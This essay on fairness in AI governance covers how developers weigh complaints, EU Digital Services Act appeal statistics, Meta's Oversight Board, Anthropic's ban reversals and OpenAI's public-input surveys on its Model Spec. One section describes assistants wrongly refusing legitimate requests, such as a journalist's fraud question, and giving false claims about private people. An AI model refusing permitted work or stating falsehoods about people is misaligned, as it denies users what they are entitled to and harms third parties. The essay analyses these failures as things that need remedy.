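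Limited aggregation would discard these complaints for the wrong reason, which is that they are small. If 5,000 of the users felt so strongly that they lost 200 units each, their complaints might count, and would then outweigh the complaints on the other side. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended adding up welfare, excluded preferences that come from malice, envy or resentment. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more broadly to counting people's preferences about what others should get. If those preferences counted, someone who wants good advice for himself and worse advice for gay couples would influence both his own treatment and theirs. In Broome's terms, the developer doesn't owe it to anyone to mistreat someone else.

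The developer should ask what complainants would lose, setting aside their displeasure at how others are treated. This test can protect people with unpopular views. A religious user who says that the assistant mocks her faith is complaining about her own treatment, and she may have a good claim even if the developer's staff dislike her opinions about marriage. An objection to sexual images of other people can also rest on more than displeasure, because the images can harm the people in them.

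Complaints based on false beliefs call for a different response. If parents complain that an assistant contradicts their belief that vaccines cause autism, their distress is real, but it doesn't entitle them to a false answer. A false answer would put their children at risk, and the parents presumably want to protect them. The developer owes them a clear and respectful explanation. A user who wrongly believes that an assistant reads her private emails may still have found a real fault, such as a confusing settings page.

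Developers can be mistaken too, as the denials about Grok's intimate images showed. A developer should check the facts before dismissing a complaint as an error, and it should tell the person who complained what it checked.

### The developer's own interest

A developer has its own reasons to keep or change a rule. It pays for the assistant, may be liable for its output, and employs people who don't want to build something they consider wrong. Just as a newspaper doesn't have to print every letter, an AI company can reasonably decide what character its product should have. If several developers make different choices, users can choose among them, which may suit a divided society better than one assistant designed by a committee.

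This is a good argument for discretion over tone, taste and features, but it is much weaker when the assistant harms people who can't avoid it by choosing a competitor. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we should ask for whom a system is aligned and what is given up to achieve that, because a system can work well for its developer and badly for the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling go further, suggesting that an assistant could still be well aligned if strong privacy protections made it unprofitable, though perhaps nobody would be willing to run it.

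The company's costs should still count, because they fall on employees and investors, and on users if a service closes. If two repairs protect the 300 equally well, the developer may choose the cheaper one. If the only repair costs $3 million, a large company could hardly call it unreasonable to spend $10,000 for each person it protects from a ruined reputation. But the developer is judging a dispute it is part of, so it has an incentive to overestimate its costs. It should state them openly enough for someone else to check.

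### Why the disagreement leads to procedure

These theories rule out some decisions, but a reasonable person could still support either side in the case of the 5,000. Even among the philosophically minded people in Voorhoeve's survey, about a third rejected the majority's answers in favor of always saving the life. A developer has to decide before this disagreement is settled, but if it simply picks a theory, it governs everyone by a view that many of them reasonably reject.

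In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI, rather than the true moral ones, that people can endorse despite their different beliefs. One way to find such principles is to work out what people would agree to under fair conditions. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version of this based on impartial deliberation. When a decision goes against people, they have more reason to accept it if someone listened to them, explained the result and gave them a way to challenge it.

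Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) argues that crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and training on a written constitution all fail to give morally controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy. Collecting more ratings from the 2,000,000 users, for instance, wouldn't justify imposing their preferences on the 300.

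But a procedure needs rules about who takes part, and the same moral disagreement arises over those rules. If the developer drew a panel of 100 at random from the 2,000,300 people in the first example, the chance of including even one of the 300 would be about 1.5%. Reserving seats for them would fix this, but the developer would first have to decide that a grave loss entitles people to more seats than their numbers alone would give them. A utilitarian and a follower of Scanlon would probably disagree about how many seats to reserve.

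Some claims shouldn't depend on the result of a procedure, even a fair one. If a perfectly representative panel voted to let assistants make sexual images of people without their consent, the people in the images would still have a right to object. A fair procedure can reach a bad decision because participants are misinformed or most of them don't care what happens to a few. People can disagree about which claims are rights of this kind, so a procedure needs limits that it can't fully justify by itself.

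People who agree on a principle still have to decide how it applies to each case. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that when people compare AI answers, the stated principles often conflict or don't favor either answer. A panel might agree that an assistant must not repeat unproven accusations against private individuals, but still have to decide whether a village mayor is a private individual or whether a withdrawn confession is proof. Razeghi argues that many of these choices become visible only in the answers a model gives after release. By then, the mayor may already have a complaint.

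## Appeals against single decisions

The mayor could ask the developer to change its rule about private individuals, or he could appeal, which means accepting the rule and arguing that the assistant misapplied it to him. AI developers have little experience with appeals about anything except banned accounts, so most of the evidence on how appeals work comes from social media.

### From a removed photo to an outside ruling

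In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes challenged Facebook's decision to remove a picture in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews disputes between people in the EU and six social media platforms, describes the case in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives someone in the photographer's position three kinds of protection, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. Under Article 17, a company that removes content or suspends an account must send a statement of reasons. It must give the facts it relied on, say whether it used automated tools, and explain why the content broke a particular rule. A notice that a photo "goes against our Community Standards" would probably not be enough.

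Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform itself, free of charge. The platform must reply with reasons and can't leave the decision solely to software. But qualified staff only have to supervise the decision, so software may still do most of the reviewing.

Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The user chooses the body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform has to cooperate in good faith and, if it loses, pay the body's fees, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. The user can also go to court at any stage.

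In the photographer's case, the Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026, so the photographer at least got the picture back, although three months would be too long to wait for a post about an election or a concert.

People who report someone else's post can use the same two routes if the platform leaves it up. For example, a woman who reports a humiliating picture of herself can appeal against a decision to keep it, apparently even if she has no account on the platform. Of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe could consider, 39% were about removing content, 44% were about suspended accounts, and 16% were about restoring the user's own content.

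### How often platforms reverse their decisions

Users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms by February 2026, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions on their own terms rather than the law. Most of these appeals are therefore probably about whether a company followed its own rules, as an appeal against an AI developer usually would be.

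Reversal rates vary widely between services. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard compiled reports from very large platforms and search engines for the second half of 2025. Companies disclosed outcomes for 45.3 million complaints and reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39.1% of them.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
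| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17,815,060 | Not disclosed |

SHEIN, an online shop, may be very bad at deciding which listings to remove, or it may remove them on slight suspicion and restore them whenever a seller objects. YouTube may make few mistakes, or its reviewers may be reluctant to admit them. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints." Under the DSA, a platform that issues such a suspension stops processing that person's complaints for a while. This is reasonable if people are flooding the system, but it lets the company that rejected the complaints also decide that they were frivolous.

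Very few people take their dispute to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. The outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes, and 85.5% of their decisions went against the platform. Maynard suggests that the cases that get this far may be stronger, or that platforms may judge themselves too generously.

A third explanation is that many platforms lose by default. If a platform doesn't send Appeals Centre Europe the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour without having seen it. Most of its decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 were defaults like this.

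| Decision by Appeals Centre Europe | Number |
|---|---|
| Against the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Against the platform, by default | 7,378 |

Platforms lost 88% of all these cases, but only 59% of those in which the Centre reviewed the content. The second figure is the better guide to mistakes, because a default decision is not a judgment about whether the platform was right. (The Commission reports that outside bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.)

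Even the 59% doesn't apply to moderation in general. Three organizations that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 reviewed cases, and platforms lost 68% of those. These groups probably chose posts they thought clearly broke the rules.

Defaults are a particular problem in disputes about suspended accounts, which most resemble the bans that AI developers impose. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but by the end of March it had decided fewer than 150 of them after seeing the relevant content. It ruled for the user in 35% of these. In other cases, platforms said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the short description on the user's profile. The user then wins by default, but the Centre hasn't found that the platform made a mistake.

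The Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If a platform suspends someone for months of behavior, it may have a good reason that this post doesn't show. It would still have to provide the rest of its evidence for outsiders to check that reason.

Getting a decision reviewed may not help either. The Centre knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had followed its rulings on the three groups' complaints. In the other cases, platforms had rejected the ruling or hadn't replied.

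Greater use has also made the process slower. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), the average handling time had fallen to a few weeks. By the next report, it had risen to 65 days, and eligible disputes had increased ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026.

The outside bodies could attract more business by siding with users, because users choose which body hears their case and platforms pay when users win. The DSA tries to limit this incentive by forbidding bodies to charge platforms more than their costs or to link their members' pay to the result. Appeals Centre Europe also got its start-up money from a trust that Meta had funded, which gives people a reason to suspect it of favouring platforms. Both concerns are good reasons for someone else to check a random sample of its decisions, though neither shows that the decisions were wrong.

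According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, eight platforms sent the EU's public database 630 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025. These entries describe each action but leave out the content, so a researcher can count removals but can't tell whether any of them was justified. X's entries arrived a median of 31 days after the decision.

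### The Oversight Board and Meta's special list

Meta's Oversight Board, which overturned the removal of the drill song, hears very few cases. People can usually apply only after Meta has rejected their appeal. Meta can also refer cases. A committee of Board members picks cases that are difficult, important and likely to affect many people. A panel decides each one, and a majority of the whole Board must approve the decision.

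In 2022, the Board received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions on individual cases, or about one for every 100,000 appeals. A user with an ordinary complaint therefore has almost no chance of a ruling. Being shortlisted can help, though, because Meta then reviews the case again. In 32 of 50 cases shortlisted that year, Meta concluded that its original decision had been wrong, a mistake it had missed until the Board shortlisted the case. The Board looks for difficult cases, so this 64% isn't Meta's error rate across all its decisions.

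The Board's rulings on posts bind Meta unless following them would break the law, and Meta has agreed to apply them to identical posts in the same context where feasible. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations but can reject them.

Meta's cross-check program shows how a company can give some people better treatment before they appeal. It gave posts from selected accounts an extra review before Meta removed them for breaking its rules. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the program's scale in 2021. Meta told the Oversight Board that the program was meant to avoid mistakes and protect human rights, but the Board concluded in December 2022 that it seemed designed mainly to serve Meta's business interests. The program favored politicians, celebrities and business partners, and Meta didn't tell the public who was on the list.

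Posts from these accounts usually stayed up while Meta reviewed them, which took more than five days on average. In 2019, a Brazilian football star posted intimate pictures of a woman without her consent, and about 56 million people saw them before Meta took them down. The extra review protected a powerful user and harmed someone who had no say in it.

It can be reasonable to check some decisions first, because if Meta wrongly removes a news agency's post during a war, millions of readers may miss it. The Board accepted that posts of public importance could get an extra review, but wanted Meta to keep this separate from reviews given as commercial favors and to hide seriously harmful posts while they awaited review. Meta agreed to 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations, at least in part.

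An AI developer could easily create a similar system by having staff call a large customer before suspending it, while letting software ban individuals immediately. Checking first may be right if a suspension would cut off a hospital, but the size of a customer's bill is not a good reason to do so. The developer could publish waiting times and reversal rates separately for free users, subscribers and large customers, so outsiders could see whether one group was getting better treatment.

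### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes figures on the appeals it receives in its *Transparency Hub* (2026). The January edition covers the second half of 2025, and the July edition covers the first half of 2026. The percentages below are calculated from the hub's rounded totals.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1,450,000 | 11,400,000 |
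| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals per 1,000 bans | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Reversals therefore roughly tripled relative to both, and greater carelessness at Anthropic is only one explanation that would fit. Its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or better at finding them. One faulty detection system may have banned thousands of innocent people, whose accounts Anthropic then restored. The mix of people who appealed may also have changed. The counts may also cover different cases, since someone banned in December could appeal in January and win in March.

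Anthropic bans accounts for reasons that include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location, according to its help page on appeals. It doesn't break down total bans by reason, so the increase could come mostly from automated sign-ups or from people using Claude in countries where it isn't available. A mistaken ban for either reason could still deprive someone of a tool they need for work.

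The reversal rate doesn't measure how many of the appealed bans were mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, and Anthropic banned 100 of them wrongly. A careful reviewer reverses 106 bans, including all 100 mistakes. A careless reviewer reverses 106 at random and corrects only about 11 of the mistakes. Both have a reversal rate of 10.6%, but the careless reviewer leaves about 89 innocent people banned and reinstates about 95 people whose bans were correct.

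The rate also leaves out people who never appeal. Even if all 42,000 reversals were correct, the number of wrong bans would depend on what share of wrongly banned people appealed and won.

| Wrongly banned people who appealed and won | Wrong bans in total | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 840,000 | 7.4% |

Anthropic's figures are compatible with every row. People may not appeal because they don't know they can, don't expect an answer, or find it easier to use another assistant. The form requires people to log in to the banned account, so anyone who has lost access to their login can't appeal in the usual way. On the same help page, Anthropic warned that replies were taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and more email. If a freelancer gets her account back after a month, her appeal counts as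 successful, although she may have lost a client in the meantime.

To estimate the number of mistakes, Anthropic could have independent reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, without telling them which accounts it had restored. If they found 20 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the true rate would probably be between 1.2% and 3.1%, or roughly 140,000 to 350,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026. The reviewers would need enough evidence to recognize a mistake, and the sample would have to be larger to detect mistakes concentrated in small groups.

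A low overall rate of wrongful bans could still be unfair to some groups. Security researchers ask about hacking, and historians of Nazism upload propaganda, so their normal work can resemble abuse. If Anthropic wrongly banned 0.5% of accounts in general and 10% of security researchers' accounts, the overall rate would barely reflect the second figure. To compare groups, Anthropic would need some information about the people in them, which it could get from a voluntary survey if it didn't want to collect it from everyone.

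The rate also doesn't measure whether the rule itself is fair. A researcher in an unsupported location will lose her appeal if Anthropic applies its rule correctly, even if the rule shouldn't exclude her.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's figures don't allow the same calculations. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports 126,597 child-safety reports and 620 government requests for non-content data in the first half of 2026, but gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to separate spreadsheets for its European data.

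Those European counts need careful reading too, because OpenAI classes warnings as suspensions of service. A high number of "suspensions" could therefore include many people who never lost access. OpenAI also counts each action separately, so removing one item and closing the account it came from counts as two actions.

Google's published totals in Maynard's comparison cover Search, Shopping and YouTube, but not its assistant, Gemini. YouTube's 9.6% reversal rate is not a useful estimate of Gemini's, because a YouTube creator appealing a removed video and a Gemini user appealing a ban would have different evidence and different reasons to appeal.

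OpenAI's rules for appeals also leave it a lot of discretion. In May 2026, *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) said the company "may" notify people and give reasons when it acts against them, and "may" reassess a decision on appeal. The company promised to reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. Another version replaced the email address for appeals with a form and mentioned additional routes for people in the UK, Australia and Brazil. A form can make it easier to submit the right details, but it doesn't show how long users will wait or who will decide.

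### Which DSA duties cover ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to get this status. OpenAI had four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*), so the additional duties will start to apply in January 2027.

The designation doesn't give ChatGPT's users a general right to appeal, because the DSA assigns different duties to different kinds of service.

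| Articles | Duty | Services covered |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Explain restrictions on what users provide, and apply them fairly | All intermediary services |
| 15 | Report complaints and reversals at least once a year | All intermediary services except small ones |
| 16 and 17 | Accept notices of illegal content, and give reasons for restrictions | Hosting services, which store information for users |
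| 20 and 21 | Offer internal complaints, and cooperate with outside dispute bodies | Online platforms, which store information and spread it to the public |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce risks to society | Very large online platforms and search engines |

Articles 20 and 21 do not mention search engines, so a service that is only a search engine doesn't have to offer these appeals, however many users it has. If it chooses to set up a complaint system, Article 15 requires it to report any complaints it receives through that system.

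ChatGPT has several functions, and whether it counts as an online platform may depend on the function. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it can respond with or without searching the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI also runs a public catalog of custom GPTs. The catalog stores what users make and shows it to the public, so it fits the definition much better than a private chat does, unless it counts as a minor part of another service.

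OpenAI's cover letter says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but doesn't list which ones. Similarly, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. It adds that the official reporting templates don't always suit such a service.

A ban from ChatGPT is harder to classify. If OpenAI closes an account because of the user's files or messages, the user could argue that OpenAI was hosting that content and owes a statement of reasons under Article 17. To claim a right to appeal under Article 20, the user would also have to show that the ban concerned a function that counts as an online platform. Both articles cover restrictions imposed because of information a user provided, so they fit a refusal to answer a question even less well.

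The designation does not settle the status of ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who used ChatGPT's search function were only part of its user base. They argue that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission agreed, it could examine how chat affects minors or public debate, but this would still not entitle a user to have a single answer reviewed.

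Duties of this kind may influence how OpenAI changes its assistant. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that OpenAI will have to assess risks every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This could be demanding because its models change so often. The assessments protect people, including third parties, without their having to complain, but if they do complain, they have no guarantee that OpenAI will answer.

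OpenAI will also have to report more often, because the European Commission requires very large search engines to publish transparency reports at least every six months. If OpenAI's reports covered bans, removed GPTs and blocked search results separately, readers could see which of its decisions people can effectively challenge.

The DSA already requires every intermediary service to give users a way to contact it that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page names an AI chat as the official contact point for European users and also gives a telephone number. The AI chat alone doesn't seem to meet the requirement, so OpenAI's compliance depends largely on whether callers can reach a person.

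### When there is nothing to restore

Appeals work best when a company has made a recorded decision that it can undo. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* describes one such case. The owner of a restricted GPT gets a notice with a link to appeal, and may be able to keep using the GPT privately in the meantime. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI can let other people use the GPT again.

Most complaints about assistants are different. If a journalist asks about a fraud case and the assistant refuses to answer, the developer doesn't normally record the refusal as a decision against her, with a date, a reason and a rule she can dispute. If she asks the assistant why it refused, its explanation may be wrong, especially if a separate filter blocked the answer. She might get an answer by rewording the question, but she still wouldn't know why the first attempt failed.

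Developers couldn't have staff review every refusal. If an assistant refused 10 million requests a day and users appealed only one in a thousand, reviewing the 10,000 appeals at five minutes each would take more than 100 people working full days. A more practical approach would be to let users press a button to record a refusal. The developer would save the conversation, note the model version and which component caused the refusal, and give priority to cases in which a mistake could do serious harm.

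A false answer also leaves no post to restore. If a homeowner has read an assistant's false claim that a contractor is under investigation, the developer might be able to send her a correction, provided it still has the conversation. But the correction would reveal that the contractor had complained about what she was told, and a reviewer couldn't simply give the contractor her private chat as evidence.

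Even users who have evidence can struggle to get an answer, and without one they have no decision to appeal against. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers used an account registered to a 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT. Within two weeks, OpenAI had replied once, and the reply didn't identify which report it was about. This was a small test by a campaign group, and OpenAI may have read reports that it didn't answer.

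The remedy may also affect other people. If a reviewer agrees that the journalist deserved an answer, the developer can perhaps give her that answer without changing anything else. Retraining the model to discuss such cases more freely would revise the rule, and one successful appeal shouldn't be enough to justify that. A series of similar appeals would be a good reason to reconsider the rule and consult the people it protects.

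### What makes a decision seem fair

Explanations don't always make decisions seem fairer. In *Common sense or censorship* (2023), João Gonçalves and colleagues tested how 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal reacted to deleted posts. They varied whether a human or an algorithm had deleted the post, and whether the notice gave no explanation, a link to the platform's guidelines or a specific reason. Participants rated the algorithm as more transparent than the human, especially when there was no explanation. Linking to the guidelines made the outcome seem less fair and reduced participants' trust.

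Outside the laboratory, explanations seem more helpful. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users in 2019, a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Of these, 37% didn't understand why, and those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. Moderators may have explained the clearest cases most often, though, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. In a study of 32 million Reddit posts, Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert found that explanations were associated with fewer removals later, and that explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators.

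The evidence for human review is also mixed. Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar (2022) had 676 people judge a system that classified posts as hate speech or signs of suicidal thoughts. Participants trusted AI about as much as they trusted human moderators, and trusted it more if they could give it feedback. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal against automated moderation. None made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. Many participants used their appeals to object to automation or to moderation in general, and reviewing one post again could hardly resolve those objections.

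An experiment by Christina Pan and colleagues (2022) gives little evidence that juries of ordinary users would seem more legitimate than company staff. They showed US Facebook users moderation decisions and varied whether the decision supposedly came from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

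None of these results shows which procedure makes the fewest mistakes. An older experiment shows that people can rate a procedure as fairer even when their opinions cannot affect the decision. In 1990, the psychologists E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and P. Christopher Earley had 179 students perform a task with a goal set by the experimenter. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could no longer affect the goal, and some not at all. The first group rated the procedure as fairest, but the second group also rated it as fairer than the third did.

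Being heard has some value even for people who lose their appeals, but a developer could exploit this by adding a friendly appeal form and never changing a decision. Suppose 1,000 banned users appeal, and 200 of them were wrongly banned. One procedure gives everyone a sympathetic conversation and restores 80 of the 200 accounts. Another sends short replies and restores 180. Users might prefer the first in a survey, but it leaves 100 more wrongly banned users without their accounts.

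A developer should measure how people experienced the appeal separately from whether the decision was correct. It can ask people, including those who lost, whether they understood the decision and felt that someone had listened to them. To check the decisions, it can have independent reviewers decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the original result or the survey answers. They will disagree about some cases, particularly where the policy is vague, and the developer should publish how often this happens instead of counting every disagreement as a mistake.

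## Changing the written rules fairly

If a hundred contractors win similar appeals, the problem is probably the rule itself. But revising it also affects homeowners who want to check a builder, reporters, and the occasional contractor who did cheat his customers. These people disagree about what the rule should be, and the developer can't wait for them to agree. Health insurers have faced a similar problem for decades.

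### Four conditions for a fair decision

In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how American health plans decided which treatments to cover. No plan can pay for everything, and reasonable people disagree about whether a small chance of saving one patient matters more than relieving the pain of many. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), Daniels and Sabin argued that people who can't agree on the right answer may still accept a decision if the process meets four conditions:

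- The public can find out what was decided and why.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant, even if they would weigh them differently.
- People can challenge the decision, and the organization can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Someone enforces the first three conditions.

Breast cancer treatment in that decade shows why the reasons matter. Lawsuits and political pressure led many American insurers to pay for high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants. Trials reported from 1999 onward found little or no survival benefit over standard treatment, apart from one whose results turned out to be fraudulent. The patients' complaints were urgent and sincere, but insurers that gave in to them paid for a harsh treatment without good evidence that it worked.

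The relevance condition would also rule out some of an AI developer's reasons. In the October 27 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A slandered man could accept that a company has to obey court orders to stay in business, but he could hardly accept that it left a false answer about him uncorrected because few people had heard of the case.

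Daniels and Sabin's conditions don't specify who should take part, and a company could decide for itself what fair-minded people would accept. Enforcement is the hardest condition for AI developers to meet because usually no outside body checks how they revise a behavior policy.

### How notice and comment works

US federal agencies make most of their important rules through a procedure called notice and comment, which Congress established in 1946:

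1. The agency publishes a notice with its legal authority and either the proposed rule or a description of the issues.
2. Anyone can send evidence, arguments or objections, usually for 30 to 60 days, without having to show that the rule affects them.
3. The agency considers the comments and keeps, changes or abandons its proposal. If the final rule would differ too much from the proposal, the agency has to ask for comments again.
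4. It publishes the final rule with its reasons and answers the significant objections.
5. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.
6. People whom the rule harms can ask a court to overturn it, for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem.

Agencies also have to justify repealing a rule. In 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had concluded that automatic belts would do little good, but had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

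In principle, this procedure meets Daniels and Sabin's conditions fairly well, since it provides public reasons, a chance to object and a court to enforce both. But it relies on people knowing about the proposal and having time to respond, and it can attract fraud, as the fake net neutrality comments showed.

### OpenAI's survey

A developer can also seek out people who would never send a comment. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

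Participants judged sample answers rather than the text of the Spec. Each participant saw 5 to 20 invented requests on which OpenAI expected opinions to differ. Every request came with four answers, three written to reflect different views of the ideal response and one from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and scored criteria for a good answer or wrote their own.

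A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Spec. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so the model may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like. Another model might also interpret the Spec's vaguer rules differently. And if OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%.

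OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and tested which increased agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher's approach caught a point about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated approach missed, but a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

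OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes, and risks the survey couldn't detect, such as large-scale manipulation. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's chain of command.

### What the survey changed

The clearest example of an adopted change concerns political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's page about the survey, reproduces the old and new wording. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new one allows political content for a broad audience, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party. The Spec contained nearly identical wording by October 27, 2025. OpenAI had already credited the survey with several improvements in its September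 12 update, published 16 days after the results.

OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that were more consequential. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but the company considered this too risky because it could enable large-scale political targeting of individuals. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the aim but said it needed to do more research and product work first, and it later put the plan on hold indefinitely.

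Refusing the first proposal was defensible, because someone who judges a single persuasive letter can easily miss what a million such letters could do to an election. OpenAI acknowledged that participants had considered each behavior in isolation, for instance judging erotica without weighing children's safety. But the company alone decided which public preferences it could set aside for this reason, and nobody outside could make it reconsider.

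OpenAI also acknowledged that the sample was small compared with the world's population, that the choice of requests shaped the feedback, and that a heavily automated process might not seem legitimate. Participants didn't see the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether the company had understood their views.

Another problem is that the survey was designed around users' requests. Judging from a follow-up study's list of the Spec principles behind those requests, erotica and political manipulation were separate topics, but privacy was not. No one was recruited for having been harmed by an assistant as a third party. A survey like this can show that people in general dislike gossip about private individuals, but it is unlikely to reveal what happens to someone after an assistant links him to a crime.

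That follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the survey to study why people preferred some answers. The researchers recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, to rank new answers. In a little over 60% of comparisons, people preferred the answer that better met the original participants' criteria. The criteria agreed with the group's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs. The study didn't ask the public to approve or reject changes to the Spec. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the shorter of their two sets of criteria often reflects the dominant views among participants.

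On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values. The assistant should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the revision and linked to the finished text the same day. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also adjusted some defaults and dropped much of its detailed style guidance.

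For *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) had a separate document made to compare the two versions. He found them similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers and didn't show how to handle difficult cases. People commenting on a rule change need to see the old and new wording side by side, along with examples on which they might disagree.

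### Experiments at Anthropic and Meta

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for an AI model. The sample was meant to represent the country by age, gender, income and region, although participants also needed some familiarity with AI. They cast 38,252 votes on short statements and added 1,127 of their own. The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, and kept those that were popular across groups with different opinions.

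The resulting constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic didn't release that model as a product, but in 2024 it drew on the experiment to add a principle about disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3.

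Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution in January 2026. It had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, and expected to keep consulting people in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology. It didn't hold a public vote or a formal comment period, so the public had a less direct role than in Anthropic's 2023 experiment.

Meta's community forums gave people more time to think. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing materials, discussed them in small online groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Most accepted chatbots being human-like and using past conversations, as long as people were informed. Meta said the results would inform its work but hadn't promised to follow them, and it is hard to trace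 any particular rule for its assistant to the forum.

| Exercise | Who set the agenda | Who took part | What changed | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
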